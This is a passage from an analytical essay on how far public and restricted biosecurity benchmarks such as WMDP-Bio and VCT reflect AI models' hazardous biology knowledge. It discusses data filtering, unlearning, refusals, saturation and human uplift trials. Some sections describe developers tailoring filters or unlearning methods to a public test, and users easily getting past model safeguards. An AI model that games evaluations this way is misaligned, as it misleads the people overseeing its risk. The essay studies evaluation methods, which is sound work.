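| Fill-in questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three common-sense and reading tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the fill-in questions, while its general ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's average score for general ability rose, almost entirely because of one reading test. This is good evidence that a model that has not read about a subject scores low on it, as Li and colleagues assumed.

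The first row of the table is more surprising, because the strongly filtered model scores 40% on the full multiple-choice set even though it appears to know almost none of the answers to the fill-in questions. If a model with no relevant knowledge were expected to score 25%, a score of 40% would imply that this model knows a fifth of the answers. On WMDP-Bio, the expected score without that knowledge seems to be nearer 40%, at least for models of this size, and larger models may be better at using the answer options to guess.

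The filter could have removed biology quizzes, so O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after filtering those with the blocklist too. Each model gained about two points on the robust questions, and the ten-point gap between them remained.

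In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of deliberately false biology to the training data. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the documents, which couldn't teach correct answers, made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

The experiment has two limits that make a low score less reassuring. The unfiltered model was weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. It scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, so the filter had little knowledge to keep out. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it still had, and the researchers call for tests at larger scale.

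The filter also removed a good deal of ordinary medicine. A random sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "memory B cells". The study separately tested harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The test therefore can't measure how much legitimate virology the models lost, which was probably a lot.

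Finally, a model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A low score for a model working from memory therefore shows little about a chatbot with web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model the right document could also read it, so the model adds less. But a novice may still need help understanding the document.

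### When developers aim at the public set

A low score is informative when the questions fairly sample everything one would like to test. They no longer do so once a developer uses them, or the papers they are based on, to decide what to remove.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazardous biology consists of 100 topics of equal size, and a public test covers 40 of them. One model is small and knows 5% of the material on every topic. Another knows half the material on every topic until its developer removes everything on the 40 public ones. Both then score close to what a model with no knowledge of biology would score, but the small model has 5% of all the hazardous knowledge and the altered one still has 30%. We can infer missing knowledge from the small model's low score because its training did not treat the 40 public topics differently from the other 60.

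The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist drawn from the WMDP-Bio papers, some of which are the sources of the benchmark's questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test collection, but that collection consisted largely of other WMDP-Bio papers and rewritten versions of them. They say that deciding where acceptable knowledge ends is a hard problem, and that they simply took performance on WMDP-Bio as their target.

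The filter probably reached well beyond the 1,273 questions, because a blocklist with so many everyday terms would catch most writing about viruses. But Li and colleagues deliberately left some sensitive topics out of WMDP, and a text on one of those would pass the filter if it used different vocabulary. Researchers could measure the filter's reach without secret questions by building the blocklist from the papers on five of WMDP-Bio's six topic areas and seeing how far the score falls on the sixth. The main cost would be retraining the models. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on all their training runs.

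Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has tailored its data filtering to the test. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A company could use the WMDP papers to design its filter and then report a low WMDP-Bio score in good faith, and readers wouldn't know that the score was much less informative as a result.

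This problem will affect most low scores that are now worth examining. Capable models ordinarily score about 80%, so if one scores 35%, its developer probably filtered the data, applied unlearning or trained it to refuse. Refusals are easy to count. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions, too few to matter. Confirming filtering or unlearning requires knowing what the developer did. Li and colleagues' inference is soundest for models whose developers did none of these things, which excludes most strong models with low scores.

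### Low scores after unlearning

This problem is worse in unlearning research, where WMDP is both the target and the measure of success. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% relied on WMDP or TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Some researchers tested their methods only on WMDP, despite Li and colleagues' own warning against this.

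Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and "actively misleading" at worst. They give two main reasons. First, the benchmarks test the material to forget and the material to keep separately, so they miss failures on questions that involve both. Small changes to the questions, not designed to trick the model, brought back supposedly removed information or worsened answers about material the model should have kept. Second, the benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions, since there is often no held-out set and the questions may be the only definition of what the model should forget.

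A very low score can indicate damage to the model as well as lost knowledge. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31% on WMDP-Bio, well below the 40% of a similar-sized model trained without most of the material. A model without the knowledge can still get some questions right by picking the longest option, so one that scores lower has probably also lost some of its ability to handle the questions.

The experiments in *Leak@k* (2025) fit this reading. When the researchers added a fifth option to the WMDP-Bio questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, the original model chose it 12% of the time. The model chose it 63% of the time after RMU and 94% after another method, NPO. The researchers took this as a sign that NPO had removed the knowledge, but noted that the model often produced gibberish. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) concludes that low WMDP accuracy alone is not enough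 evidence of selective forgetting.

One reply defends unlearning more than it defends the benchmarks. Many critics say that unlearning is shallow because the removed knowledge is easy to bring back. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that the tests used to show this can themselves put information into the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU and trained a small model on some of them. Its score on the rest went up, although they say those questions concerned different people, and facts about one invented author can't reveal facts about another. The model must have picked up patterns in the questions, so a score that recovers after unlearning may partly reflect answer shortcuts.

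Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate what unlearning achieves. Results also depend on how answers are marked. In one of their experiments, the removed knowledge seemed to return almost completely when the model only had to choose a letter, but hardly at all when the text of the answers was scored. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. For WMDP-Bio, that would mean marking written answers and giving up the cheap automatic scoring for which Li and colleagues chose multiple choice.

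## Comparing public and restricted scores across models

Better grading would make a WMDP-Bio score a fairer measure of what a model knows, but it would not show whether the benchmark is a good substitute for restricted tests. Finding that out requires giving both kinds of test to many models and comparing the results. The tests may rank the models in the same order but show different amounts of improvement in the newer ones.

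### The same ranking with different growth

Suppose a company releases five models in sequence and gives each a public test of 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP-Bio, and a restricted test of 322 questions, the size of VCT. The scores are invented.

| Model | Public test | Gain | Restricted test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | | 10% | |
| B | 75% | 15 | 18% | 8 |
| C | 85% | 10 | 25% | 7 |
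| D | 88% | 3 | 40% | 15 |
| E | 89% | 1 | 55% | 15 |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, but between C and E the restricted score more than doubles while the public score rises by four points. Those last two steps account for two thirds of the total growth on the restricted test and about a seventh on the public one. Someone who followed only the public test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

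The flattening is obvious in the scores themselves but not in a correlation coefficient. The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.84, and the correlation between the two rankings is 1, so a paper that reported either number would make the public test look like a good guide.

Even the two tests' agreement that E is ahead of D is partly due to luck. On the public test, E leads by one point, or about 13 questions. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 101 questions, E on 57 and D on 44. The margin of error on E's lead is then about 20 questions, so D could easily come out ahead on another set of similar questions. On the restricted test, E's lead of 15 points is about twice the margin of error, even though that test has only a quarter as many questions.

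The public test in this example is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation usually occurs below 100% because most tests contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on 8% of the questions, a model that knows all the biology will score 92%. Separating the models would require harder questions, because adding more of the same difficulty would reduce the sampling error but leave the scores bunched near the top.

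A saturated test can still serve as a first screen before fuller testing, which is one of the uses Li and colleagues intended for WMDP. With a threshold of 80%, models C, D and E would all go on to the fuller tests, but the screen would not show that E needs attention much more urgently than C.

### Epoch AI's comparison in June 2025

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations that eight AI companies had reported. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies most often used VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of WMDP. Ho and Berg also plotted scores on these and several other biology tests over time. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but two years later they scored clearly above experts on most tests and close to the maximum.

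VCT was the exception, because even the best model, o3, scored only 43.8%. Ho and Berg considered whether mistakes in the test might keep the highest achievable score not far above that. They rejected this because about half the questions would have to be faulty, a very high share for a test whose questions had been extensively reviewed.

Ho and Berg also judged VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. VCT's questions deal with practical problems in growing and handling animal viruses, depend on tacit knowledge, and are meant to be impossible to look up. WMDP's questions seemed to them more like a science quiz, perhaps because it was designed for research on unlearning. LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work, but it covers biology in general. Its ProtocolQA section tests whether models can find errors that the question writers put into published protocols,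 and Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

These are good reasons, but they are based on how the tests were made. Ho and Berg had no measure of what people can do with each model's help, so they could not check whether VCT scores predict it better than WMDP scores do. VCT doesn't directly measure the danger either. SecureBio says the test deliberately leaves out "overtly hazardous material", as well as general methods in molecular biology. WMDP-Bio and VCT are therefore both proxies, though VCT is harder, more practical and better protected.

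*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, takes a more confident view. It argues that WMDP concentrates on theory, which leaves doubt about whether high-scoring models are useful in practice, and that VCT appears to remove this doubt. The article discloses that one of its writers advised on WMDP. VCT does remove part of the doubt, since a model that can diagnose a failed experiment knows more than textbook facts, but it is still a written test.

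The June 2025 comparison also found that models from different companies were hard to rank. Each company ran its own private tests on its own models, so people rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's test. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not say how it would have done in Anthropic's trial on acquiring bioweapons. The tests that had been run on every company's models were mostly saturated.

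### Restricted scores in 2026

SecureBio's dashboard has since made that kind of comparison much easier. SecureBio highlights two results, that leading models have surpassed the human experts and that their biology scores are still rising.

In April 2026 an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. That was eight points above o3's score a year earlier. The rise is only slightly larger than the margin of error for comparing two scores on 322 questions, but it fits the longer trend on the dashboard. Newer models have probably raised the record since then. VCT still had plenty of room for higher scores in April, while scores on WMDP-Bio were already clustered between about 80% and 90%.

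The same assessment included three other restricted tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 questions that require written answers, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

| Restricted test | GPT-5.5 before release | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
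|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

Refusals can distort the ranking in the last column. SecureBio scores each model only on the questions it answered, which is fair if refusals are random. They probably aren't, since the questions a model refuses are likely to be the more dangerous ones, which may be harder or easier than the rest. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 63.2%, but it would score about 53%, level with GPT-5.5, if every refused question counted as wrong, and 69% if every one counted as right. Each score also has a sampling error of about ten points because there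 are only 96 questions, so the order of the four models is uncertain.

Refusals are a smaller problem on the public WMDP-Bio benchmark, where gpt-oss-120b, for example, hardly ever refused. Comparisons between public and restricted scores are therefore biased when the models have safeguards. The closer a test's questions are to dangerous knowledge, the more of them such a model will refuse, and the less its score will reflect its knowledge.

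SecureBio also compares models with the human experts who took each test. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on VCT, the second model to do so after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once models beat every expert, percentiles no longer show differences between them that remain visible in their raw scores. Two such models would both be at the 100th percentile even if one scored 52% and the other 80%.

Expert scores are also a poor way to put different tests on one scale. In 2025, o3 scored twice as high as the experts on VCT, but on ProtocolQA it scored 78% against their 79%. This doesn't mean that VCT is the easier test, because the VCT experts answered in the harder format and faced obscure problems that few people have encountered.

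### One company's models on both kinds of test

xAI's cards for its Grok models report public and restricted scores together. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares that model with the earlier Grok 4 and with people. The scores are from before xAI added its safeguards, so refusals should not have distorted them much. WMDP-Bio and the three parts of LAB-Bench are public, and VCT is restricted.

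| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| ProtocolQA (LAB-Bench) | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA (LAB-Bench), reading scientific figures | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| CloningScenarios (LAB-Bench), planning genetic cloning | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| VCT | 55% | 54% | 22% |

From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, the score rose on the public biology set, WMDP-Bio, and fell by one point on the restricted one, VCT. The rise is larger than the sampling error on the difference, which is about two and a half points, and it means Grok 4.20 got nearly a third fewer questions wrong. The fall is much less certain. The margin of error on that difference is nearly eight points, so Grok 4.20 may be several points better or worse than Grok 4 at this kind of question.

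The table therefore doesn't prove that the two sets disagree, and one pair of models can't settle much. A company would report progress in hazardous knowledge if it looked only at WMDP-Bio, but none if it looked only at VCT. xAI says that the two models are broadly similar in biology and chemistry, and that most of the improvement came from FigQA because it had trained the new model on images.

Scores rose most on FigQA and CloningScenarios, which are both public. A public set can evidently still measure improvement if its questions are hard for current models. In this comparison, the difficulty of the questions and the skill they test seem to have mattered more than whether they are public.

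xAI writes in its card that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, but its own table shows the model seven points ahead. It also describes all of these tests as "public benchmarks", although for VCT only the paper is public, not the questions.

SecureBio reported in April 2026 that the highest VCT score it had recorded was 52.0%, yet xAI gives 55% for Grok 4, a model from 2025. Either SecureBio had not tested Grok 4, or the two organisations ran the test differently. The second seems more likely, because o3's VCT score also depended on the version and format. If xAI used an easier format, comparing Grok 4's score with the human score of 22% overstates the model's lead.

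xAI has also published different VCT scores for the same model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives 60% for the version that businesses use and 71% for the version in the consumer app, on the text-only questions. The later card gives 55% and does not mention leaving out questions with pictures, which may be why the score is lower. On WMDP-Bio the business and consumer versions scored 87% and 88%. So the restricted score varied by 16 points across three reports on one model, and the public score by one. Some of that stability comes from the simplicity of WMDP-Bio's format, and some of it from saturation, since a test that barely separates different models will barely separate two versions of the same one.

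xAI's card for Grok 4.6 lists a "Biosecurity VCT" separately from VCT, which could cause confusion. A narrower set of questions may measure danger better, but its scores should not be mixed with those on the full test. Comparing "VCT" scores across models requires checking the questions, the format and whether images were included.

### Which questions still separate models

A percentage score counts every question equally, including those that all current models get right. RAND, an American research institute, has looked at the questions more closely. Its researchers reported in *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (November 2025) that leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) then asked what benchmark data can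 show about AI's new capabilities.

Item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

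Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and a is 1.5 for every question. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, the weaker model succeeds 98.9% of the time and the stronger one 99.8%, so hundreds of such questions would hardly distinguish them. On a question with a difficulty of 3.5, they succeed 32% and 68% of the time, and a few dozen such questions would be enough. The easy question would have been useful when models had abilities around 0, but it is no longer informative about the leading ones.

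Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer separate the leading models, but some still do, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. The invented example at the start of this section shows the same pattern, with scores still rising on the hard questions after levelling off on the easy ones. The finding suggests that some questions in a public benchmark may still be informative after its average score has levelled off, and researchers could report scores on those separately. However, the link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is a theory that statistics on test answers can't confirm.

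SecureBio's dashboard takes a related approach. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single number, following the method of Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities. An index of this kind remains useful as the easy tests saturate, because the hard ones still distinguish between models. It can also compare models that have not all taken the same tests. But it measures what the tests have in common, and for biology tests much of that may be skill at answering difficult questions of any kind.

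### The part that general ability plays

Correlations between public and restricted scores are hard to interpret mainly because, as with the withheld WMDP questions, strong models do better than weak ones on almost any test. WMDP-Bio and VCT scores would therefore correlate even if neither test measured hazardous knowledge in particular. Scores on a French history test would probably correlate with VCT scores too. xAI notes, without surprise, that its most capable model also has the most dual-use knowledge.

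Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, WMDP scores rose from 87% to 91% in biology, from 83% to 90% in chemistry, and from 79% to 91% in cybersecurity. Biology improved least, and a general improvement would explain all three rises. The scores are not evidence that the new model had learned anything special about pathogens.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined the same problem for AI safety tests generally. They combined each model's results on a range of ordinary benchmarks into a single score for general ability, then measured how closely its results on safety tests followed that score. Many of the tests followed it closely, so the researchers warned that a company could present a general improvement as an improvement in safety. With tests of hazardous knowledge, the mistake would be to see an ordinary improvement in ability as a specific increase in danger.

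If hazardous knowledge increases with general ability, more able models are more dangerous, and a public test that measures ability is still a useful warning, whatever its questions are about. This is a fair point about ordinary models. But WMDP-Bio would then predict danger no better than a general benchmark, and there would be little reason to build a special set of biology questions, let alone to worry about which ones to publish.

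A hazard-filtered set is useful if it shows differences between models of similar general ability. There is some evidence that WMDP-Bio can do this. The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested lowered the WMDP-Bio score far more than it lowered general ability, so the questions must measure something more specific. It is unknown whether a restricted score would also have dropped. VCT is too hard to have answered this for such a small model, which would presumably have scored close to the minimum with or without the filter. The comparison would require training filtered and unfiltered versions of a much stronger model, which would be expensive.

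An easier check would use scores that SecureBio already has. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test are both modelled on VCT, but the first covers dangerous pathogens and the second covers routine laboratory methods, so the second is a natural control for the first. If models' scores on the routine test predict their scores on the pathogen test almost perfectly, the pathogen test mostly measures laboratory know-how. If some models do much better or worse on pathogens than their routine scores predict, the pathogen test measures something more specific, and one could then check whether WMDP-Bio measures it too.

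GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and 56.2% on the routine one, but this gap means little by itself, because the pathogen questions may just be easier. Comparing the gap across models is more useful. Refusals would limit this comparison, since Claude Opus 4 declined to answer nearly all of the pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 declined about a third. The comparison would work best on models tested with their safeguards off, or on openly available models, which seldom refuse and whose training data researchers sometimes know in detail.

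## Comparing benchmark scores with trials on people

Two question sets can give similar results, yet both may poorly predict what people can do with a model's help. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model to some people but not others and comparing how they do. Two February 2026 studies did this with biology novices. In one, AI help did not raise the share of novices who completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, but in the other it made a large difference on written and computer-based tasks.

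### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, whose 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025.

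Participants worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

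Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on VCT and two parts of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. One of them, o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

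Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that AI would more than double the completion rate.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Core sequence, actual | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

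AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group succeeded at this about six days sooner, and the difference in success rates was statistically significant among regular attenders, though not quite among all participants. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have either lowered or raised the chance of success. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, and five very different tasks are a weak basis for a claim about a typical one. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part, since it makes a fivefold improvement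 from these models unlikely.

### Why strong scores led to so little

The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the researchers calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. Even the forecasters' ratio of 27 to 12 is within the trial's margin of error. The forecasters were wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been right about how much AI would help.

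Another possibility is that the questions miss hands-on skill. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's tests, Cai points out that VCT measures only single-turn conversations. In its questions, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, so the model only has to diagnose it. A novice has to notice that the cells look unhealthy, explain this to the model and then carry out the advice with little practice. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done.

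However, growing cells doesn't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most with this task.

Novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants' belief that AI was helping them fell between weeks two and eight. Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which could also be because the advice was often poor.

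On DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but it requested the correct ones at about the same rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) present an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

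If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a better benchmark could have revealed it without any human participants. Grok 4, a model from the same summer that the trial did not use, did worse than people on the public test CloningScenarios despite its high VCT score, which may have been a sign of the problem. Wrong advice would also mean that the trial understates how much newer models can help a novice. SecureBio sells access to tests of written answers, so it has some financial interest in the conclusion that the quality of answers matters, but other researchers could check the errors in the transcripts.

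### Written and computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one programming task each, either with AI or with the internet alone. Six of the sets, including VCT and ABC-Bench, were restricted. The two public sets were LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects.

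Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets the two studies together as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds for answering a question and 1.4 is a ratio of probabilities for finishing a laboratory task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the popular shorthand for such studies partly because the shorthand doesn't specify which quantity a study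 estimates.

The models' own scores were a good guide to whether AI would help people, but not to how much. The table's scores for models alone are the average model's score on the pathogen test and, apparently, the best model's score on the other tests.

| Test | AI alone | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49% | 25% |
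| LAB-Bench | 61% | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 28% |

On the molecular biology test, novices using AI got about half as many questions right as the model did by itself, and scored below the experts' 33%. On VCT, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without AI and 22% for experts. They beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam. Publishing test questions can compromise trials on people as well as model scores. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that exam early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

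ABC-Bench was a better predictor. On designing DNA fragments, where models had beaten the median expert, novices scored 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. On disguising the fragments, the models' weakest task, both groups of novices scored zero. On a long virology design problem, AI gave no advantage (0.53 with it, 0.58 without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given all the participants the key published paper. AI may help partly by finding the right document, which a benchmark of recalled knowledge doesn't measure.

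The study shows that novices can reproduce much of a model's written knowledge without understanding it, though the exact proportions are uncertain because only ten people answered all the written questions. None of these results show that a benchmark score predicts anything beyond the benchmark, because the novices were scored on the same kind of question. A novice who copied every answer from the model would get exactly the model's score.

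Anthropic's trials suggest a similar split. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures in which Claude gave no detectable advantage. In Anthropic's later trial on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon, people with Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors. The later trial used both better models and a written task, so either could explain the difference.

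### Tacit knowledge and access to equipment

Sceptics about AI and bioweapons had pointed out the gap between written tests and laboratory work before these studies appeared. Ho and Berg discuss two of their objections. One is that making a weapon depends on somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill people acquire by practice. Multiple-choice questions generally can't test it, and neither can a trial in which people write plans. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

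Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated. In their reading, expert virologists do not treat hand skills as much more important than the other obstacles. They add that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, such as the usual cause of a certain kind of failure, so high scores on tests of it should still worry people who regard tacit knowledge as the main barrier. On equipment, they note that many people already have access to laboratories, and that some would dispute whether an attacker needs one. They conclude that both objections have some force but do not rule out the danger, and that settling the first would require at least laboratory trials.

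In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few novices finished the core sequence, with or without AI, that inexperience is clearly an obstacle over eight weeks. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a protection. More than half the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which lends this some support. Whether that success matters depends on how much harder the rest of a real attempt would be, which the trial wasn't designed to measure.

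The trial provides almost no evidence about equipment, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Ho and Berg had foreseen that this could make a laboratory trial overstate the effect of AI. They also foresaw that a trial could understate it, since a real attacker might have more time and determination than paid volunteers. People with some training might also gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level biology could ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern for growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

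### Calibrating the two kinds of set

These problems affect both gated benchmarks and hazard-filtered public proxies, because restricting access to questions doesn't make them more like what a beginner does at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues picked their models using one restricted test and two public ones, and high scores on all three did not lead to more novices finishing. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the best-known public proxy, so neither study compared it with human results.

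Calibrating a benchmark would mean measuring how much human performance changes as the model's score rises. A trial in which one group uses many top models at once gives only one data point, which is too few to estimate that relationship. Researchers would have to give models with widely different scores to separate groups of novices and include a group without AI.

A trial with five models and a control group would need some 2,100 people. By the formula Hong and colleagues used for planning, detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability takes about 350 people per group. Marshall and colleagues describe such trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and argue that they can't replace tests of models. Counting how many steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information about each participant. Developers could also keep the questions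 novices asked during a trial and put them to each new model, with experts marking the advice. This would create a benchmark in beginners' own words, and its makers could publish the harmless questions and restrict the others.

A trial using WMDP-Bio would have to include weaker models or use only the harder questions, and the researchers would have to deal with answer shortcuts. For VCT, every model would have to take the same version in the same format, with the model's safeguards off. Safeguards may make little difference to a persistent person, since about 90% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. VCT's makers would also have to give access to the trial team, which ideally would have had no part in writing the questions.

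Even a calibrated score would predict only performance in a trial, and estimating the danger from that takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. After they saw the actual results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range.
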